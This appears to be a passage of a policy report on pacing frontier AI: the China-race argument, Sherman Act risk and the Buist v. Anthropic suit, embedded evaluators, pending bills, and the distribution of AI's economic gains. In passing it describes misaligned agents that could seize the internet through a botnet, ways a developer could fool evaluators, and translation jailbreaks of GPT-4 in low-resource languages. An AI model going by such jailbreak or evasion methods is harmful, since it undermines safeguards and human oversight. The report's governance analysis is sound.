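Many American politicians oppose limits on AI because they think China would take the lead. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Bessent said in September, in a remark quoted by Chen and Li. They argue that the first country with far more capable AI could gain a decisive military and economic advantage. China won't stop, they say, so every month that American developers wait brings it closer to winning, and its victory would be worse than the risks of going fast. That last claim depends on what modellers of AI races call enmity.

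If every American developer copied Anthropic's six-week delay while Chinese developers kept their pace, the 93-day lead over the best Chinese open-weight model would shrink to 51 days. A second such delay would leave nine days, and a third would end the lead. The argument is therefore a serious objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but a weak one to a delay of a few weeks. The true lead may be longer than 93 days because of private models.

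The arithmetic assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace. But if distillation is the main reason they have caught up, as the US official told Reuters, they would slow down too, because they would have no better models to copy. American officials can't easily claim both that China depends on copying and that it would pull ahead if there were less to copy. If the other people Reuters spoke to are right, and engineering and algorithms matter as much as distillation, China could overtake the United States if American developers stopped advancing, though it would have much less computing power.

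A lead is also worth little if nobody can control the AI. An American system that escaped its developer's control would endanger Americans first. A developer in a hurry may leave its model's weights easy to steal, and stealing them would give China the model anyway. Anthropic delayed partly to protect against such theft, so some of the delay may preserve the American lead.

The other reply is that both countries could slow down together. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, collects statements by Chinese leaders about keeping AI under control. The later Qiushi essay contains a stronger one. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs AI Safety Connect, told a Chinese interviewer that the two countries must agree on what not to do, since nobody will slow down while a rival refuses to (张, 2026, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*).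 He would start with monitoring and responding to accidents.

These statements show that the Chinese government takes the danger seriously enough to talk about it, so "China will never cooperate" is a poor excuse for not asking it to. But no Chinese official has publicly offered to limit the country's own companies, and the statements don't show that the government would accept such a limit. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that people who worry about AI still have to make China "properly scared".

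Export controls complicate any such bargain. They help the United States stay ahead while it takes precautions, and they give it something to offer in return for Chinese restraint. But the Qiushi essay cites them as a reason the great powers can't cooperate on military AI or assess risks together. The complaint serves China's interests, since China wants the chips, but American negotiators can also infer from it what Beijing would probably ask for first.

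## Whether rivals should be allowed to agree to slow down

A deal with the Chinese government would achieve little if American developers couldn't also agree to slow down together. The small number of companies helps, because five chief executives can settle on a common pace and check that the others are keeping to it far more easily than fifty could. But competitors who agree to hold back a better product are acting as a cartel does. This gives people who mainly fear the developers' power a reason to forbid such an agreement, even though it could slow the race that others fear more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly proposed an agreement of this kind in September 2026, and within a week customers had sued Anthropic and three other companies.

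### From a petition to a lawsuit

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping development. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

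Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as the ones responsible, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two would be far more useful now than in 2023, when calls for a pause had made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

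Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, and Anthropic committed to doing this at once. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Lastly, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify their compliance. Amodei knew that the second step might be illegal, and he suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

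The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law. The day after that, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) sets out this sequence, which became the core of *Buist v. Anthropic*, the case four paying subscribers filed on 18 September.

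The Trump administration was unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said on 15 September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He gave this as his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and said efforts to limit the technology were part of a "conspiracy".

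Two weeks later Trump brought the same rivals together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks in the two-page agreement. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

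The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". None of the four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI.

In October the administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging". "Moat" is investors' slang for whatever protects a business from competitors. By then the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they wanted as "broad", but Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

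Amodei said in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his second essay, on 30 November, he outlined five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to obey speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

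### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost any business contract, since a bakery that promises its bread to one shop can't sell the same bread to another. Courts therefore apply the section only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

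Some agreements are illegal *per se*, or in themselves. If two bakers fix the price of bread, a court won't consider evidence that the price was fair or that they needed the money for cleaner kitchens. Agreements between competitors to produce less are usually illegal per se too, because scarcity also raises prices. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under a test called the rule of reason. If the two bakers share a delivery van, a court would weigh any harm to competition against benefits such as cheaper deliveries.

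Whoever brings a case under section 1 of the Sherman Act has to prove that there was an agreement. A company that slows down by itself hasn't broken that law, even if it does so after seeing a competitor slow down and hopes that others will follow.

A safety purpose may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Nicholas Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks the decision could defeat a safety defence for an AI slowdown. He explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that Congress decided in the Sherman Act of 1890 that competition produces better results, so a court is unlikely to accept that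 competition is too dangerous for a particular industry.

Safety can still count as an improvement to the product. Two developers who work out together how to stop coding agents from deleting files can say that their customers get something better. But if they agree to delay their next models on the grounds that competition makes everyone reckless, they are using the engineers' argument. The disasters Amodei fears would mostly hurt people who aren't customers, but antitrust courts mainly look at benefits to customers in the market concerned.

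Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But a company that counted on leniency and lost a private antitrust suit would owe the plaintiff three times the damage suffered. An official in Washington can promise that the federal government won't sue, but customers and the states' attorneys general still could. A president's approval doesn't make an illegal agreement legal either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies weren't immune just because federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The White House Accord would therefore be little protection if its signatories later met and discussed launch dates.

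### Test results, standards and speed

Sharing test results is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have an arrangement to exchange safety information through an industry non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, but only those that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have limited the tests this way because they feared regulators.

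Results from unreleased models would be more useful, since a developer can still fix a danger before anyone is exposed to it. But they also show competitors how good the next product will be and roughly when to expect it. A company that learns its rival's model is disappointing can postpone its own launch or keep its price up. Developers could avoid much of this problem by sending their results to a neutral tester, who would warn other developers about a dangerous ability without sharing the model's general scores or launch date.

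A common safety standard is usually lawful, but companies can write one to keep competitors out. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of the association that writes the country's model electrical code. They voted down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. One of them argued that it was immune from antitrust liability because many governments adopt the code as law, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1988.

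An AI standard could exclude open-weight models if it required controls that only the owner of a closed model can apply, such as banning a customer. It could keep out start-ups by requiring tests that cost $20 million each. Those risks are smaller if small developers and independent researchers help to write the standard, and if it specifies what a model must not do and lets developers decide how to prevent it. A standard can also become an agreement on how often companies release models, for example by requiring every new model to spend six months in testing.

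An outright limit on the rate of progress carries the most legal risk, because a court could treat it as an agreement to produce less and condemn it without considering the reasons. The Supreme Court's usual statement of that rule comes from a 1984 case about televised college football, but the court didn't apply the rule there because a sports league can't exist without some agreements between its teams. It looked instead at the effects of the NCAA's limits on broadcasts, and still ruled against the NCAA. AI developers might argue that safe frontier AI also requires agreements, because no company can make it while the others race. That argument would be difficult for companies that have sold frontier models for years and called them safe.

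An agreement about the pace of a technology also has an awkward precedent. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it. They allegedly held back equipment that protected the public, whereas Amodei wants to hold back dangerous capabilities so that protection can catch up. But dangerous and protective capabilities are hard to separate in AI, because a more capable model may also be better at finding security flaws before criminals do.

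Companies might want a slowdown even if they thought AI was perfectly safe. Suppose each leading developer spends $6 billion to train a new model every four months, or $18 billion a year. If they all agree to wait six months between models, each spends $12 billion a year, saving $6 billion, and loses no customers, because nobody else has anything better to sell. An agreement that let the companies keep the savings would deserve more suspicion than one that made them spend the money on safety research or pass it on in lower prices, because it would be more attractive as a cartel.

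The legal risk also depends on how developers commit themselves. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions of it, and the legal risks below follow his assessment:

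| How developers commit | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Nobody can rely on the others |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a joint agreement, but real | One company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| All sign one binding agreement | High | A court may refuse to consider the safety reasons |
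| A law orders them to stop | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

A slowdown works best when every company makes a firm promise, tells the others when it has a problem, lets someone check that it is complying, and is penalized for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. So if the companies keep the arrangement vague to reduce their legal risk, they also make it less likely to work.

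### The case against the four companies

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent every paying subscriber in the United States. They say that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They want an injunction and triple damages.

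The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, without relying on leaked emails or secret witnesses. In their complaint, they say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky. They don't claim that the safety worries are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI will get out of human control if profit-making companies decide how to keep it safe through private agreements. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, which American law allows competitors to do together.

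The case looks weak on the public evidence. Praising an essay isn't the same as accepting a limit, and nobody has pointed to a date, number or penalty that the four companies agreed on. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, but they would have to show that the companies spent those weeks planning a slowdown rather than, say, comparing safety tests. They would also have to show that this harmed them, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after the plaintiffs sued.

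Even a weak case can change how companies behave if the potential damages are large. If 30 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, the damages would be $720 million, or almost $2.2 billion after tripling. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December. The first test will probably come when the companies ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge would then assume the facts in the complaint are true and decide whether they could amount to an illegal agreement. Until then, cautious lawyers will tell executives not to discuss the pace of development with competitors. When Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks in November, it presented the delay as its own decision.

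### Exemption, guidance or neither

Felstead wants narrow legal protection for safety agreements. One possibility is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which encourages competitors to do research together. Courts must judge the joint ventures it covers by their effects, and companies that register one with the government pay ordinary instead of triple damages if they lose an antitrust suit. The act doesn't cover agreements that restrict output, but Felstead would extend it to restrictions that respond to a specific danger, as long as the process was public, temporary and open to review. Another model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law.

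Without waiting for Congress, antitrust officials could give companies guidance on which agreements are allowed. The Justice Department and the FTC used to publish guidelines on when competitors may work together, but withdrew them in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on new ones. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, voted against the withdrawal, so he isn't opposed to all guidance. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object.

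The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Another objected to letting officials weigh safety against competition at all, since they might then have to weigh every other social goal too. A third wanted ordinary regulation, arguing that the big developers had shown they had no incentive to protect the public. At least one was open to an exemption, because explicit coordination without clear legal limits could be "a slippery slope".

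Lawyers and campaigners outside the Chamber have also argued that companies don't need an exemption. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than one might think from the argument about an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and would create a structure for the safety talks instead. David Sacks, the technology investor whom Trump made his AI adviser, replied that companies are free to slow down on their own.

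Sacks is right about the law, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down alone. But one company slowing down achieves much less than several doing so, as in Gan's model. Anthropic has said that stopping alone would mostly change which company was in front.

Guidance from officials would probably be enough for sharing test results and setting standards, where courts already consider an agreement's effects, but not for a limit on speed, because it couldn't stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act offers one way around this problem without a new law. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But the president would have to want the agreement, and a court might doubt that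 the act covers an agreement to make less, since Congress wrote it mainly to increase production in emergencies.

An American antitrust exemption wouldn't protect the companies from European competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

The "moat" complaint is only partly fair to the companies. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic slowed down and nobody else did, Moonshot and other followers would catch up within months. An agreement among the leaders would make their position less secure unless a law also slowed newcomers down. Ferguson objected to that combination, which he said would create "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". A speed limit could avoid most of the problem by applying only to models more capable than any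 now on sale. A company that was behind could then catch up freely but couldn't race past the leaders.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Any agreement to slow down must let each company verify that the others are complying. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a developer with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company was keeping its promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

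A small promise in Amodei's November essay gives an idea of the work involved. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future AI more capable. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one, the wait costs Anthropic

14 × (1 − 1/*k*) days

of progress at the new speed. That is seven days if the new model doubles the speed of research, and about 11 if it makes research five times as fast.

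An evaluator would need to know when training ended and which model each research team used over the next two weeks. The company's computer logs should show both. But a company could cheat by saying that training hadn't finished, or by giving its researchers a nearly finished model. To catch that, the evaluator would have to follow the training itself and talk to the people running it. Bills from cloud companies could provide a second check on how much computing a developer had used, but those companies include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also compete with the developer.

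The same evaluators could work at several developers and tell each company only whether the others had kept to the limit. That would protect trade secrets and reduce the information passing between competitors. It wouldn't remove the legal risk, because a court can find a conspiracy among companies that deal only with a go-between. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had organised a conspiracy among five book publishers, though each had signed its own contract with Apple.

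Evaluators have begun work at two companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR had employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports, and its other evaluators get less access. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. METR therefore already works inside two of the companies that would have to trust each other, but there is no limit on speed yet for it to check.

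Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors can do their job only because the government requires banks to admit them and can fine banks heavily. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's investors pay them well, they may end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. He quotes a blogger, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

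The terms announced since then meet some of these objections. Evaluators who can publish without the company's approval can embarrass it, which a listed company has reason to care about. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement after a harsh report and lose only some reputation. An evaluator who found that Anthropic had broken its 14-day promise could say so publicly but couldn't make it stop.

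The promise would also do very little to slow AI development. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says he should have written 85 instead of 50. Even if full recursive self-improvement took six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous levels, which he considers optimistic, a 14-day wait for each would total only 84 days. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and a first small step, and it does give evaluators a precise rule to practise on.

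### Bills that would put a government in charge

If a law set the pace of AI development, companies wouldn't need to agree on one, and the law could give evaluators the legal powers that Karpf thinks they lack. The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary measures. In early August it reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier developers but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

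*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals by members of Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act doesn't set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would deal with models that are dangerous in customers' hands, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one, the danger that the July signatories singled out.

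The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's five principles. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, which would give them a reason to consider people other than their customers. The act is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it this month, they wouldn't apply until June 2028. In September, Amodei forecast that agents able to take over the internet would arrive between March and September 2027.

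A government that controls the pace of AI development also gains power over the companies. An unpublished Commerce Department order took two Anthropic models offline in June, and a regulator in that department could use this power to favour companies friendly to the president. Congress could make such favouritism harder by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, giving companies a quick appeal to a court, and having the embedded evaluators report to Congress as well as to the department.

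## Who gains from AI built by a few companies

Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits, so it matters how large they are and who gets them. A few companies could earn enormous profits and still leave the public better off. They could also charge very little but build nothing useful for poor people.

### What AI is worth to its users

Economists measure what customers gain as consumer surplus, the most they would have paid for something minus what they paid. A student who would have paid $50 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a surplus of $30 a month. If the chatbot is free, her surplus is $50.

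Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated these amounts in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) by surveying about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. They asked whether each user would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each sum gave a demand curve, and the area under it gave the average value of keeping access. Anyone who gives up a subscription also saves the fee, so the answers already account for what people pay.

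The average in March 2026 was $124.50 a month. With 115.3 million users, that gives

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion a year

up from $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the latest growth came from new users.

Half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for less than about $11.50, but 12% refused even $500. If each of them is counted at $500, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average, so roughly an eighth of users get almost half of the measured benefit. Frequent users and people who use AI at work value it most, while income makes little difference.

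The survey question was hypothetical, and people might accept less if someone offered them real money. The estimate also leaves out businesses, other countries and any harm from AI, such as addiction or lost expertise. Most importantly for the argument about concentration, the survey asked about losing all AI tools at once. If only Claude disappeared, most of its users could switch to ChatGPT or Gemini and lose much less. The $183 billion is therefore the value of having AI at all, not the value of having it built by the present number of companies.

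Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users get most of the benefit, because a July 2025 forecast put that year's worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at only $14.2 billion. Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024, against about $7 billion of American revenue, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). But revenue has grown a lot since the forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that came from businesses, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but consumers' share of the benefit is probably smaller than it was.

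### Falling prices and rising bills

AI of a given ability gets cheaper very quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models through the same tests of science, mathematics and programming. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed sales on the gateway OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. How fast prices fall depends on what one measures:

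| Measure | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given test score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 80% to 90% lower |
| List price per token, adjusted for quality (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% lower |
| Average price that buyers paid per token (Zhang and colleagues) | 17% lower |
| Cost of running the best models through a test (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3 to 18 times higher |

Last year's level of ability is now available for a fraction of the price. Bills can still rise for buyers who always want the best model, because it does far more computing for each answer. Du (2026) finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier.

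Better algorithms explain most of the decline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these improvements cut the price of a given score to about a third each year. To separate the causes, they compared open-weight models with closed ones. Competition among hosts keeps an open model's price close to its running cost, so the price falls mainly because the technology improves. Prices fell somewhat faster when closed models were included, and the researchers attribute the difference to competition. This method is rough, because closed developers may also have improved their technology faster. Cheaper hardware accounts for the rest of the decline.

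Competition seems to work mainly through new products. Zhang and colleagues found that developers rarely changed the price of a model already on sale. Instead, buyers moved to better models launched at similar prices, so the typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks. OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most, but the finding suggests that low prices depend on a steady supply of new models. A merger that left one developer with no reason to hurry would probably slow the decline in prices, and an agreement on pacing might too.

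### Where the profits go

The companies that sell AI to the public keep much less of the money than the companies that supply the chips. These are the figures for the third quarter of 2026, which in Nvidia's case ended in late October:

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | 67% |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | 59% |
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion | 11%, on the company's adjusted figures |
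| OpenAI | $10 billion | a loss of about 109% |

Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar of revenue. The Korean news report *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) puts TSMC's profit at 51 cents per dollar, though the company also makes chips for phones. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures, including an adjusted margin that leaves out some costs, such as pay in shares. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's revenue, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports its operating loss of $10.9 billion.

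AI models can be cheap to use while chips are very profitable because competition is strong among developers and weak among chip suppliers. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and answers 1,000 questions in that time, so each answer costs 0.2 cents. If a better algorithm lets the chip answer 3,000, developers have to pass on the saving or lose customers, so the price falls to about 0.07 cents. If customers then ask five times as many questions, developers need two-thirds more chip time. Nvidia can keep charging the same price because buyers have few alternatives and all want more chips.

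Investors also cover the difference between what customers pay and what AI costs. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, observes that AI companies further from the end user earn higher margins, and says that investors are currently funding the boom's profits. OpenAI, for example, spent more than twice its revenue. Selling the models doesn't necessarily lose money. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 brought in about $6 billion, cost about $4 billion to run, and roughly broke even after salaries, marketing and office costs, not counting the cost of developing it.

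Anthropic's customers, however, now cover its compute costs, which makes today's prices look more sustainable. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. At the end of 2025, it had earned only about 67 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. If investors stopped covering OpenAI's losses, OpenAI would have to raise prices, spend less on new models or get cheaper chips.

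Nvidia spent $28.1 billion that quarter on dividends and share buybacks, about three times its operating expenses, which include research. Some of that money reaches ordinary people through pension funds, but the richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. At its current rate, Nvidia earns $261 billion a year, more than the estimated surplus of all American consumers. The two figures cover different groups, since Nvidia sells worldwide and the surplus leaves out businesses, but they make it hard to argue that companies keep only a tiny part of the gains.

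### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a strong example of a large AI company serving the public. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and released its code. By 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute were offering more than 200 million predicted structures for free. Scientists have used them to study malaria and many other diseases. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

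Google could pay a large team to work on AlphaFold for years without expecting a product, which few universities could do. Computing power mattered less, since the main training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Public money was also essential, because AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists, most of them publicly funded, had been depositing in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. Within months of hearing how Google's DeepMind had built AlphaFold, a university team led by David Baker built a system that was almost as accurate. The public would therefore probably have got something like AlphaFold without Google, but later.

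DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3, which appeared in May 2024 and can also predict how proteins bind to potential drugs. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, develops drugs and had an obvious commercial interest in the model. DeepMind at first withheld the code and limited how many predictions outsiders could run. In November 2024, after more than 1,000 scientists had protested, it released the code for non-commercial use. By then other groups were building open versions that drug companies could use as well. Google's wealth made the original free release possible, but competition did more to keep the technology open once it had commercial value.

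### Languages and needs that attract little money

OpenAI's own tests show how much worse AI can be for people whose languages attract little investment. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 85.5% on a multiple-choice exam in English, 84.1% in Italian and 62.0% in Telugu, although Telugu has more native speakers than Italian. The gap has since narrowed. On a similar exam in 2025, GPT-5 scored about 91% in Spanish and 81% in Yoruba. Exams are a limited test, because a model can choose the right answer in Yoruba and still write the language badly.

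Speakers of these languages can also pay more for the same request, because developers charge by the token and models break unfamiliar words into more tokens. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it published an example in which the same short text took 27 tokens in English and 159 in Telugu with its previous system, and 24 and 45 with the new one. The Telugu speaker's price fell from almost six times the English speaker's to a little less than twice as much.

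AI can become more dangerous for everyone when developers neglect small languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu. When they tried several languages for each request, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers therefore have a good reason to close such gaps even where few customers can pay.

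More competition among AI companies wouldn't necessarily spread the gains more widely. The drug industry has dozens of large companies, yet only 37 of the 850 new medicines and vaccines that reached the market between 2000 and 2011 were for neglected diseases, according to Pedrique and colleagues (2013). Patients with these diseases couldn't pay enough to make more of the drugs profitable.

Competition can even make the neglect of smaller groups worse, as the economist Peter Steiner showed for radio stations in 1952. Suppose 90 million people want an AI tutor in English, 8 million want one in a smaller language, and all would pay the same. If rivals split the English market equally, 11 companies would each have more than 8 million customers there, so only the twelfth would do better by choosing the smaller language. A single company could charge everyone more, but it would serve both groups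 if the 8 million paid enough to cover the extra cost, because a second English tutor would only take customers from its first.

Concentration is to blame when somebody would serve a neglected group but can't get what they need from the leading companies on reasonable terms. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so its customers pay roughly four times what its products cost to make. A Nigerian start-up might have enough customers to cover the cost of a Yoruba voice assistant if chips were cheaper, but not at today's prices. Concentration would also be to blame if the start-up had a good assistant but phone makers refused to let it work properly.

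Most of the gap in how well AI handles different languages seems to exist because companies neglect less profitable markets. A shortage of text to learn from and expensive chips make it worse. Large companies have also done some of the most useful work on closing the gap. In 2022, Meta released a translation model for 200 languages, free for non-commercial use.

Public agencies can fill some of the gaps. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, using AI weather models from Google and a European public forecasting centre. Farmers could use the forecasts to decide when to plant, a service that matters a great deal to them but would earn an AI company very little. The ministry could do this cheaply because others had already paid to develop the models.

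### Countries without a leading developer

*Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), finds that the largest firms in the supply chain are in the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands don't have a leading AI developer, but they make chips, memory and chipmaking machines that developers depend on. These three countries earn a lot from AI and have bargaining power, while most other countries only buy it.

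These countries depend on foreign companies and on the governments that regulate them. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, a hospital in Brazil that relied on Fable 5 would have had to find another model that day, with no vote and probably no way to object in court.

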